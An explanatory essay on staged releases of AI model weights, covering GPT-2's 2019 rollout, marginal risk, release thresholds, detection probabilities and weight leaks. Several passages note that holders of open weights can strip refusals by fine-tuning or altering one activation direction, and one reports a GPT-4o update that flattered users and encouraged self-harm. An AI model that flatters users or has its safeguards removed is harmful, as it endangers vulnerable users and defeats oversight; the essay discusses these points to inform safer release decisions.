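# Designing staged releases of AI model weights so that each stage informs the next decision

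## What a staged weight release is

In a staged weight release, a developer makes an AI model available in steps and decides before each step whether to take it. The developer might begin by releasing a small version of the model, hosting the model on a website where people can use it but not copy it, or giving access to a few chosen testers. If nothing alarming turns up, the developer goes further, and the last step is usually to publish the full model for anyone to download. Nobody can undo that step, so the developer has to use the earlier steps to learn whatever it wants to know before deciding to publish.

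### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and their final values hold what the model has learned. Open weights are weights that anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's involvement. The term is narrower than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data and the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. They can still run and modify it, which is what matters for misuse.

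Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can copy the files, and the developer has no way to find, correct or delete those copies. Özcan and colleagues say that such models come with "no undo button". If a dangerous flaw turns up later, the developer can publish a better version, but people can keep using the old one.

Neither the licence nor the model's safety training does much to prevent misuse of weights that a developer can't recall. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals at little cost by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). Users sometimes weaken the safety training by accident while adapting a model to an ordinary purpose.

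Hardware is a different kind of obstacle because the developer doesn't control it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or some $200,000 before the cost of servers. Most people can't afford to buy that hardware, but anyone who can rent the same processors by the hour can still run the largest models. Developers also publish small models, trained to imitate large ones, that run on a personal computer.

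With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's own servers, and people reach it through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests and get answers. The developer can log what users do, limit how much they use, block an account, or shut down the service. Some services let customers fine-tune the model without giving them the weights. Some people still get past filters and misuse the model, but the developer can respond unless the weights leak. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

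### What can change from stage to stage

Solaiman places releases on a scale from fully closed to fully open and treats staged release as its own level, defined as gradual release over a predetermined amount of time. This is a little awkward, because staging is a way of moving along the scale, and a predetermined timetable with no decisions in it is only a slow release. From one stage to the next, a developer can change the size or capability of the model, the form of access, or the audience, and each choice gives the developer a different kind of evidence.

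Staging by size means publishing the weights of a small model first and those of larger models later. Each release is irreversible for that size, because published weights can't be recalled. People who download the small model can do whatever they like with it, including removing its safeguards, so their behaviour is a fair sample of what people do with open weights. But they are using a weaker model than the one the developer has to decide about next.

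Staging by form of access has the opposite trade-off. The developer keeps one model throughout and moves it, for example, from a chat page to hosted fine-tuning to a download. Only the download is irreversible, and everything the developer learns before then is about the model it is considering releasing. But users of a hosted model know that their activity is logged, and they face filters and cannot remove the safety training at will. If little misuse appears during a hosted stage, the model may be harmless, or the controls may have worked, and those controls disappear when the weights can be downloaded.

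The audience can grow too, from contracted research partners to vetted specialists to the public. A chosen group can look hard for particular dangers, and defenders can use the time before a wider release to prepare, but the group cannot behave like the people whom the vetting kept out. Testers may also fear losing early access next time if they publish something unflattering. To address this, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. If the chosen group receives the weights themselves, the developer depends on every member to keep them secure.

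### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in the post *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 wrote unusually coherent text for its time, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonation and spam in bulk, so it published only the smallest version. It had announced no plan to release the others and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that the company revised its stance in May and began to speak of a "staged release".

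| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Announcement and technical paper |
| May | 355 million | about a quarter | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | about half | A first report on the release, and a template agreement for sharing models |
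| 5 November | 1.5 billion | all of it | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI's early posts give the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the last release to 264 days after the announcement.

OpenAI staged access by audience as well as by model size. While the public had the smaller models, four research institutions studied the larger ones. Some did so under a legal agreement that barred them from sharing the model and required a progress report every four weeks.

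*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the release, gives several purposes for the pauses. The company wanted time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew, and to let findings from the smaller models inform what it did with the larger ones. It also wanted to give researchers time to prepare for misuse and the public time to become more sceptical of what it reads. Any benefit from giving people time to adapt doesn't depend on what the developer learns in the meantime, but a pause can inform the next step only if some possible finding would have changed that step.

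OpenAI never specified in its 2019 publications on GPT-2 exactly which findings would change its release plans. In May it listed factors it had weighed, including ease of use, the likelihood that others would replicate the model, and evidence of use in the wild, but it set no threshold for any of them. It came closest in August, when it wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could plausibly change its plan to release the largest model. Solaiman and colleagues added in the November report that examples of misuse in the wild would affect the timing of releases, but OpenAI did not specify how much misuse, by whom or by when.

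By November, one of OpenAI's partners, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had reported that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned on four kinds of extremist writing and then generate propaganda for each. OpenAI released the largest model anyway. That may well have been the right decision, since its monitoring had found talk of misuse but no working examples. But nobody could check whether the Middlebury result was the kind of partner finding OpenAI had meant in August. The report's recommendations acknowledge that weighing harms and benefits before publication had proved difficult, and that the field urgently needed principled frameworks for doing it.

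Researchers at Cornell University, another of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small last increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. Its argument was that the public already had the 774-million model, not that a score of 6.91 was safe.

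### Marginal risk

That is an argument from marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Withholding a model prevents only the harm that people could not have done without it. Marginal risk therefore depends on whether people have substitutes, which are other models or tools that would give them much the same dangerous capability.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a harmful task, 30 succeed with models they can already download, and 32 would succeed with the new one. Releasing the new model would then add two successes. If no comparable model existed and only five people would succeed by searching the web, the same release would add 27. The model is the same in both cases, but a developer could reasonably release it in the first and withhold it in the second.

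Thinking Machines, an American AI company, applied this test in 2026 to its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests to see what they could do without refusals. The altered versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattack tasks and remained comparable to models already available for download. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. It did not consider a comparison of raw capability sufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make an existing capability easier to use.

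The estimate of what a release adds can depend on which substitute the developer compares it with. A hosted model of equal skill is a poor substitute for an open one if its provider blocks dangerous requests, so a developer who compares its weights with the best hosted systems will understate what the release adds. Small increases also add up. If the count starts at the illustrative 30 successes and ten releases in a row each add two, each release looks negligible compared with the one before it, but the total rises to 50.

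Other groups also keep releasing comparable models while a developer waits. During the GPT-2 pauses, students at Brown University published a similar model, in part to show that they could. By November other groups had released larger models than OpenAI's, and OpenAI continued with its plan partly to give the field a complete test case. A pause can therefore lower the marginal risk of the next step without revealing anything about the model. The lower risk is a legitimate reason to go ahead, but a developer who mistakes it for evidence from the stage will overestimate how informative its stages were.

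### What a stage needs in order to inform the next one

A stage can inform the next decision only if the developer sets the criteria in advance. Otherwise, the developer can treat almost any result as justification for continuing the release, and the GPT-2 record shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether this happened.

The monitoring must also cover local use, meaning what people do with downloaded weights on their own machines. OpenAI watched public forums and websites with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this mainly detected less skilled actors, and that states and sophisticated criminal groups could be operating unobserved. The less likely the monitoring is to detect misuse, the weaker a null result (a stage that ends with no misuse observed) is as evidence of safety. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that the absence of catastrophe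 from open weights so far is not evidence of safety.

Steps in model size have to be small enough that behaviour at one size predicts behaviour at the next. Each new GPT-2 model was two to three times the size of the previous one, and the credibility of its text rose gradually on the Cornell scale. Other abilities, including dangerous ones, might rise more abruptly.

The pauses between stages have to be long enough for misuse to appear. OpenAI's pauses between GPT-2 releases lasted about three months each, but its own report describes turning GPT-2 into a working malicious tool as slow work. The next model may therefore have been released before anyone had finished building such a tool with the previous one.

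Some developers now offer hosted access to a model first and publish its weights later. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, announced a new model on the company's own service with its weights still closed. The company planned to publish them the following week, once outside safety testing was complete. A policy document that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, posted on 3 December 2026 required the company to consider staged release for some stronger models, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). The document was gone from DeepSeek's site a day later, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). Developers have been slower to set criteria for staging. When Thinking Machines set out its approach, it listed the evidence needed to justify moving from one stage to the next as an open question, and it left its stop conditions for a later document.

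## Stating the next decision and what would change it

Evidence from a stage is relevant to a release decision only if some possible result would lead the developer to choose differently. The developer can check this by writing down beforehand what it would do after each result.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. A test is worth its risks only between the two, where its result can determine whether the doctor treats. Likewise, a developer who is nearly certain that a model is harmless, or that it is dangerous, has little use for another stage.

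### Writing the decision down

A usable statement of the next decision names the weights, the harm, the alternatives and the date. A question like "Should we open the model?" is too vague to be settled by any finding. For an invented model, the statement might read: "By 1 March, decide whether to publish the 70-billion-parameter weights, keep the model on hosted access, or give it to hospital security teams for three months and then publish. The harm is that people without specialist training use the model to break into hospital networks that they could not have broken into with models already available for download."

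Writing a separate statement for each harm helps, because a stage that would reveal a wave of spam might reveal nothing about weapons. A developer who considers only "publish" and "don't publish" may also miss the best choice. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four options: hosted or gated access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release with default safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. In its model, each option is best under some assumptions.

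The date of the next decision sets the period over which the developer counts benefits and harms, and the people running the stage must have their findings ready by then. Commey also wants the release memorandum to define what would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, or a failure to deploy promised protections.

In a 2024 report on open-weight models, the NTIA, a US government agency, recommended a similar format for government monitoring. Officials would pair each risk with indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a set of possible responses. Developers can use the same format, provided that at least one response changes what they do with the weights.

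### The release threshold

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, meaning that publishing it would cause the harm in the statement. Releasing a safe model gains B, and releasing a dangerous one loses H, both measured against the best alternative to publishing. The expected gain from release is (1 − p)B − pH, which is positive only when

p < B / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the release threshold. If H is nine times B, the developer should release only if the probability of danger is below 10%. If H is 99 times B, the threshold is 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, states the same rule in odds, saying that a developer should deploy only if the odds of danger are at most one divided by the loss ratio. When H is nine times B, that limit is odds of one to nine, which is a probability of 10%.

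B and H are measured against an alternative, so changing the alternative changes the threshold. Suppose publishing a safe model is 10 units better than shelving it, and publishing a dangerous one is 90 units worse. The threshold is then 10/100, or 10%. If hosted access would already provide six of those ten units without adding harm, publishing adds only four, and the threshold falls to 4/94, or about 4%.

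H also has to be a marginal figure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Other leading open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably, so gpt-oss-120b added little to what people could already download, at least for the harm this test measures.

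The marginal harm also differs between groups of users, and a single figure for "attackers" would hide this. At the illustrative rate in Commey's model, a sophisticated attacker has about a 61% chance of finding an adequate substitute within a year. Publication therefore raises that attacker's expected capability at the end of the year by only about 39% of what the released AI model offers. Casual attackers with no other route gain nearly all of it.

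### What a null result is worth

Take a prior probability of danger of 20% and picture 1,000 models about which the developer knows equally little. Two hundred are dangerous and 800 are safe. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the stage would show a warning sign if the model were dangerous, and assume for now that safe models never set off an alarm. If d is 10%, the stage exposes 20 of the dangerous models, and 180 pass through it quietly along with the 800 safe ones. The probability that a quiet model is dangerous is then 180/980, or 18.4%. If d is 90%, only 20 dangerous models get through, and the probability falls to 20/820, or 2.4%. In general, after a null result the probability of danger is

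p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The table applies the formula to three illustrative starting points.

| Detection probability | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18.4% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 70% | 1.6% | 7.0% | 23.1% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Setting the formula equal to the release threshold t and solving for d gives (p − t) / (p(1 − t)). This is the lowest detection probability at which finding nothing during a stage can justify release. If the prior p is 20% and the threshold is 10%, the stage needs a detection probability of 0.1/0.18, or about 56%.

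In the example, a developer who starts at 20% should withhold the weights unless something changes. A warning would only confirm that choice, and silence would reverse it only if d exceeded 56%. If d is 10%, neither result changes the decision, so the developer did not need the stage to make it. A developer who starts at 5% should release the weights unless there is a warning. Even a weak stage could therefore change that developer's decision, but whether it justifies the delay is a separate calculation.

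False alarms weaken a null result. Kaur's general version uses the rates at which a procedure produces a harmful result when the model is dangerous and when it is acceptable. If those rates are 90% and 10%, one quiet run, meaning one with no harmful result, lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 2.7%. If they are 90% and 85%, a quiet run lowers it only to 14%, because the procedure sets off alarms for almost any model and a quiet run is mostly luck. A developer can get close to the simple formula by investigating each alarm before counting it.

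### Estimating the detection probability

We can learn little from a finding of no misuse until someone estimates d, the probability that monitoring would find misuse if there were any. OpenAI cited minimal evidence of misuse as one of its reasons for publishing the two largest GPT-2 models, but Solaiman and colleagues did not estimate d for OpenAI's monitoring. They concluded more narrowly that low-skilled actors, the ones the monitoring could detect, posed a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought.

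One way to estimate d is to list, in order, the events that must all happen before the developer hears of misuse, and to estimate the probability of each given that the earlier ones have happened. The figures below are invented, for a dangerous model and a single group that might misuse it during the stage.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The group tries | 80% | 80% |
| It succeeds | 60% | 48% |
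| It leaves a trace that outsiders could find | 50% | 24% |
| Someone notices the trace and connects it to the model | 40% | 9.6% |
| That person reports it to the developer | 70% | 6.7% |

No single step looks hopeless, but multiplying them gives about a 7% chance of hearing about a given group. If ten such groups act independently, the chance of hearing about at least one rises to about 50%, still below the 56% in the example. Independence is a generous assumption, because if all ten write in a language that none of the monitors reads, the chance is hardly higher than it is for one group.

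Open weights damage the later links most, because developers can't detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar chain for public databases of AI incidents in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and warn that the biases at each step multiply. Dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers usually reach the databases, but terrorism-related incidents are less likely to, because governments may suppress them for national security reasons.

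Cybercrime gives a sense of the size of such gaps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of roughly $500 billion a year in worldwide damage. The larger figure includes spending on defence, so the ratio between the two is not a reporting rate, but the reported losses still greatly understate the total.

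Veterinary scientists Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011) used this method in *Combining information from surveys of several species* to estimate how confident Sweden, Finland and Norway could be that they were free of a dangerous fox tapeworm that had never been found there. Swedish meat inspectors had examined about 88,000 pigs over ten years without finding it, but this was weak evidence. An inspector had roughly a 10% chance of spotting the damage in an infected pig, then a 20% chance of sending a sample to a laboratory, which had a 40% chance of identifying the parasite. Few pigs would have been infected even if the parasite were present, so a year of inspections had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Most of the evidence came from tests on about 3,000 foxes.

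Starting from even odds, Wahlström and colleagues put the probability that Sweden was free of the parasite at 99% by the end of 2009. They assumed that if the parasite were present, at least 1% of foxes would carry it. When they lowered the assumed share to 0.05%, the probability fell to 54%.

The assumption turned out to matter. Miller, Olsson and colleagues (2016), in *Support for targeted sampling of red fox (Vulpes vulpes) feces in Sweden*, report that a fox shot in 2010 carried the parasite, and that a national survey then found it in three of 2,985 foxes, or about 0.1%. The parasite may have arrived after 2009, or earlier testing may have missed it. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 300 foxes, about what Sweden tested in a typical year, has only a 26% chance of including an infected animal. A developer makes the same kind of assumption when it estimates how many people would misuse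 a dangerous model during a stage. If the true number is a few and the developer assumes hundreds, its estimate of d will be far too high.

A developer can measure some of the links. Kaur recommends a positive control, which involves running the same test on a model known to have the dangerous capability and counting how often the test reveals it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the rate. For monitoring, a developer could have colleagues plant realistic but harmless traces and count how many are reported. That would measure the last two links in the table, but the developer would still have to guess whether anyone would try.

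For a fixed set of test prompts, d can be calculated directly. If a model produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000, Kaur calculates that a 520-prompt test will produce no harmful output 59% of the time, so d is 41%. At a rate of one in 10,000, d is about 5%.

### When experts disagree, and when the numbers are guesses

Experts will disagree about p, B and H, but sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Suppose three of them put the prior at 5%, 20% and 50%, as in the table of null results. After a quiet stage with a detection probability of 90%, all three estimates fall below the 10% threshold, and the experts can agree to release. If the detection probability was only 10%, their estimates remain about as far apart as before. Wahlström and colleagues saw the same effect when they lowered the prior probability of infection from 50% to 20%. This raised Sweden's estimated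 chance of being free of the parasite in 2000 from 53% to 82%, but by the end of 2009 the choice of prior made no difference.

B and H affect the threshold only through their ratio, so experts who can't agree on the value of either may still agree that one is about ten times the other. If their ratios run from 4 to 19, the threshold lies between 20% and 5%. A posterior probability of 2.4% is below every expert's threshold, so all of them would permit release, but at 7% only some would. The developer can run the calculation for every credible combination and concentrate on the estimates that change the decision. If those estimates still change it when the decision is due, someone has to choose whose estimate to use. It is better to make that choice before the stage, when nobody knows which expert the results will favour.

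Sometimes the experts' range is too wide to use. In their work on incidents, Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. By that rule, a panel that puts p between 0.1% and 20% has not estimated it. The developer could still plan for the top of the range and check whether the stage can reach the 56% detection probability that a 20% prior requires.

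One objection is that most of these numbers are guesses, and a formula makes them look like measurements. Commey's results lend this some support, because they show that trying many guesses doesn't remove the influence of whoever sets the ranges. Over 2,048 combinations of inputs, keeping the model under controlled access came out best in 7.7% of cases when Commey used narrow ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide.

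But a developer who doesn't write the numbers down is still guessing. If they publish after a quiet stage, they are assuming that d was high enough, and others can't challenge that assumption unless it is stated. Anterola and colleagues label their inputs for cyberattacks as illustrative. When they applied the same method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a threshold, but the exercise showed which evidence was missing.

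The decision also often needs much less precision than the formula suggests. In the worked example, it depends only on whether d is above 56%, so 7% and 15% lead to the same choice. A developer who can't trace misuse of downloaded weights can usually tell which side of 56% d falls on. The example includes decimals so that readers can check the arithmetic. In a real release memorandum, "about 18%, if we would catch one dangerous model in ten" is safer than "18.4%", because the assumption stays with the figure when someone quotes it.

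## Choosing who gets the model first and in what form

Once the decision is written down, the developer has to choose who will use the model next and how much they can do with it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) uses "staged release" to mean publishing smaller models first. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, instead uses it to mean opening one model to a gradually wider group, perhaps beginning with auditors or expert testers.

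Many companies now release models to gradually wider audiences. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes lengthy release processes that begin with internal use, continue with trusted outside testers and a few products or countries, and end with general availability. Seven developers disclosed the stages of their releases.

### A smaller model or a smaller audience

A developer that releases a smaller model first still has to predict what the larger one would add. Releasing the larger model to a smaller audience avoids that problem, but the early users differ from later ones, often because someone picked them for those differences.

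Whether the developer learns more from giving the full model to a few specialists or from publishing a smaller one depends on the harm. Few people can judge whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, and a smaller model may give none, so for that harm the developer learns most by giving specialists the full model. Making fake pornography takes no expertise, and the amount made depends on what large numbers of people choose to do. For that harm, publishing a smaller model may teach the developer more than a hundred careful testers would.

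### From internal use to public weights

A developer who keeps the same model throughout can widen access in about six steps. It can skip some of them or change the order of the middle ones.

| Step | What the developer can learn | What stays unknown | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What the model can do, with and without its refusals | What outsiders would think of trying | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
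| Vetted testers on a hosted model | Whether specialists can get dangerous help, and which defences need work | What untrusted people would attempt | Access, yes, but testers keep what they learned |
| Public hosted access | What a large, varied crowd attempts under monitoring | What people would do without filters or logs | Access, yes, but users keep the outputs |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What people train the model to do, and how well it works | What people who avoid a monitored service would do | Yes, if the tuned models stay on the developer's servers |
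| Weights to vetted recipients | How the safeguards fail from the inside | What attackers would attempt, and whether anyone has made extra copies | Only if every recipient protects and then deletes the files |
| Public weights | Whatever misuse leaves a visible trace | Private use on people's own machines | No |

Staff already hold the weights during internal use, so they can strip out the refusals, switch off the filters and see what an attacker with the files would see. Few developers have reported doing this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. (Thinking Machines has since reported such tests for Inkling.)

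Outside specialists bring skills the developer's staff may lack, and they can start preparing defences. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Thinking Machines compares this to the computer security practice of privately telling a software maker about a flaw so that it can issue a patch before the flaw becomes public. The developer can close a tester's account at any time but can't take back an attack method the tester has already seen.

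Public hosted access lets many more people test a model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a trial with more than 10,000 testers making 1.7 million images a day. Developers can also easily correct a hosted model. After outside evaluation found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and OpenAI could not recall.

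Solaiman points out, though, that users of most hosted services can do little more than send a request and read the answer. Outsiders also have trouble checking what the developer learned. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. A reviewer who reads that the developer found no misuse during a hosted stage should therefore ask how many people used the model, what they used it for, and how many of their conversations anyone examined.

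### Hosted fine-tuning with few restrictions

Hosted fine-tuning comes closer to open weights. On Tinker, a service run by Thinking Machines, customers train a model with their own data and training methods, while the company keeps the weights and can monitor usage or revoke access. Users can get more dangerous behaviour from a model by fine-tuning it than by prompting it, so this stage can reveal some kinds of misuse that would otherwise appear only after the weights are published.

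A company that sells fine-tuning would normally try to block harmful training data. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer offering fine-tuning as a stage before opening the weights will typically not want to restrict the data, because the point is to observe realistic misuse. If the service rejects a collection of malware, the developer learns that its filter works, but not how well the model could have written malware after training on it. They add that without restrictions, malicious users would have little or no incentive to disguise their data.

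This may be too optimistic. A user who worries only about rejection can stop disguising their training data, but one who worries about the police still has a reason to disguise it or wait for the weights. An unrestricted service also helps any attacker who uses it. Thinking Machines lists the ability to maintain guardrails as an advantage of hosted fine-tuning, but the more guardrails a developer keeps, the less the stage resembles open weights. A possible compromise is to accept almost any training data, test each tuned model for dangerous abilities, and cut off access to any that have them. The developer would then see what people tried to build and whether it worked.

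### Splitting, locking or encrypting the weights

Casper and colleagues discuss three techniques that might fit between a hosted service and a download. None of them would let users run the full model independently, so the developer would keep some control.

In split deployment, the user's machine holds some of the model's layers (the successive blocks of calculation that turn an input into an output) and the developer's server holds the rest. Users could study and alter their part, and the developer could end the stage by switching off the server. But attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and researchers don't yet understand how the difficulty grows with the model's size or the share that stays hidden. Split models are also slow, because the two machines have to communicate for every small piece of text a language model writes.

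Hardware locking ties a model to specific secure hardware, a kind of specialised equipment that less wealthy developers may not be able to afford. Casper and colleagues think hardware locking could help only in niche applications.

Encrypted inference relies on homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The developer would publish an encrypted model, but it alone could encrypt inputs, so people who downloaded the files would still need the developer for every request. Existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and even the smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, has 124 million.

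### Weights for vetted recipients

A developer who wants outsiders to examine the whole model therefore has to send them the weights or let them work on the developer's machines. Safety researchers want this white-box access, which lets them inspect and change a model's internals, because it exposes weaknesses that prompts may not. For example, researchers have found that they can remove a model's refusals by altering a single direction in its internal activity, and that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. Thinking Machines credits these discoveries to open weights.

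A small, trusted group can be effective at finding weaknesses in the model's weights, since those weaknesses exist no matter who looks for them. The group may not need to download the weights, either. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that developers could give safety researchers privileged access through a research API.

Publishing the weights also produces evidence, but it arrives too late to affect the decision about that model, so the developer can use it only for the next model.

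### Thinking Machines' path

In July 2026, Thinking Machines proposed a staged release in which each group gets access to the model for a purpose. Defenders first get hosted access so they can find and patch weaknesses. Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model to build tools such as classifiers that detect dangerous requests. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access. The public gets monitored access, and the weights may be released afterward.

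At each step, the company wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports, so the sequence isn't fixed and may not end in publication. It also wants to move through the stages quickly, because what defenders learn goes out of date as AI improves.

Most of this path serves to strengthen defences, and the company expects to learn about patterns of misuse only from monitored public access. If three groups of trusted users finish their work without incident, the developer has learned very little about attackers, though a head start for defenders can be worth having even if the developer learns nothing from it. A developer who dropped the public stage to save time would lose most of the evidence about misuse while keeping most of the defensive benefit.

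### The GPT-5.6 preview as a hosted comparison

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, a hosted model with strong cybersecurity skills. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI used milder wording in public, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government about its trusted partners' participation.

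The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. The Commerce Department cleared a wide release after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, as Stan reported in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026). The model was public by 9 July, according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026), so the restricted stage lasted about 13 days.

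OpenAI wanted to know whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. Twenty trusted partners are well placed to report on legitimate use because they notice when a filter blocks ordinary security work, but they can't show much about how well the safeguards resist hostile users. OpenAI tested that with hired testers and automated attacks, which took more than 700,000 hours of processor time.

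A developer could learn little about publishing weights from even a perfect result in OpenAI's preview. Several of the preview's safeguards run on OpenAI's servers, including classifiers that check answers as the model writes them and reviews of suspicious accounts, and anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without those safeguards. OpenAI could also keep the preview short because it could still tighten or withdraw access after the public launch. When it announced the preview, it planned general availability within weeks and named no finding that would prevent it. A developer of open weights shouldn't copy that plan, because published weights can't be withdrawn.

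### What vetted users can't show

Vetting makes a stage safer by keeping out people who would misuse the model, but these are also the people whose behaviour the developer most needs to predict. Suppose one member of the public in 1,000 would attempt the harm named in the release decision. A random group of 100 people would include at least one such person about 10% of the time. If vetting turned away nine in ten such people, the chance would fall to about 1%. Among 10,000 unvetted users, at least one would almost certainly attempt the harm.

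If the developer only waits for misuse to appear in the vetted group, the detection probability can't exceed that 1%, however good the logs are. Finding no misuse would then lower a 20% probability of danger only to 19.8%.

Vetted users can reveal much more about what the model can do. If skilled testers spend weeks trying to get a harmful result and fail, less skilled attackers will probably fail too. But the developer has to assign this task, because trusted customers will not take it up on their own. The developer also has to give testers the freedom an attacker would have, since a tester who can't fine-tune the model may fail where someone with the weights would succeed.

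The developer should record defenders' successes with the model as evidence of both defensive value and danger. If a hospital's security team uses early access to find 50 serious flaws in its systems, the hospital can fix them. But the result also shows that the model can find such flaws, and other hospitals may run the same software without the patches.

### When a vetted recipient leaks the weights

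The leak of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, 12 days after its hosted release, shows how a reversible stage can become irreversible. During the public trial, Stability AI also let approved researchers download the weights through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which it dates to 17 August, records that the model reportedly leaked on the forum 4chan before its release date and that users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. The official release followed on 22 August, according to *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022).

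The leaked weights more likely came from a researcher's copy than from the hosted service, because researchers already had the files on their own machines and nobody needed to break into the service to get them. Stable Diffusion ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card, so people could use the leaked files at home immediately. Stability AI could still have shut down its hosted trial, but that would no longer have prevented people from getting the model.

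Meta had a similar experience in 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, which it offered to researchers who applied for access. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that a 4chan user posted a link to the entire package soon after applications opened.

If each recipient has the same chance q of leaking the weights, and recipients leak independently, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

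1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The rates below are illustrative.

| Chance of a leak per recipient | 5 recipients | 20 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the developer can approve only ten before the chance of at least one leak passes 10%, even though the risk sounds small for any single application. We can't estimate the true rate from two famous leaks, because nobody counts the vetted releases that stay secure. If a recipient is a whole laboratory, the rate depends on how many people there can copy the files, and for how long.

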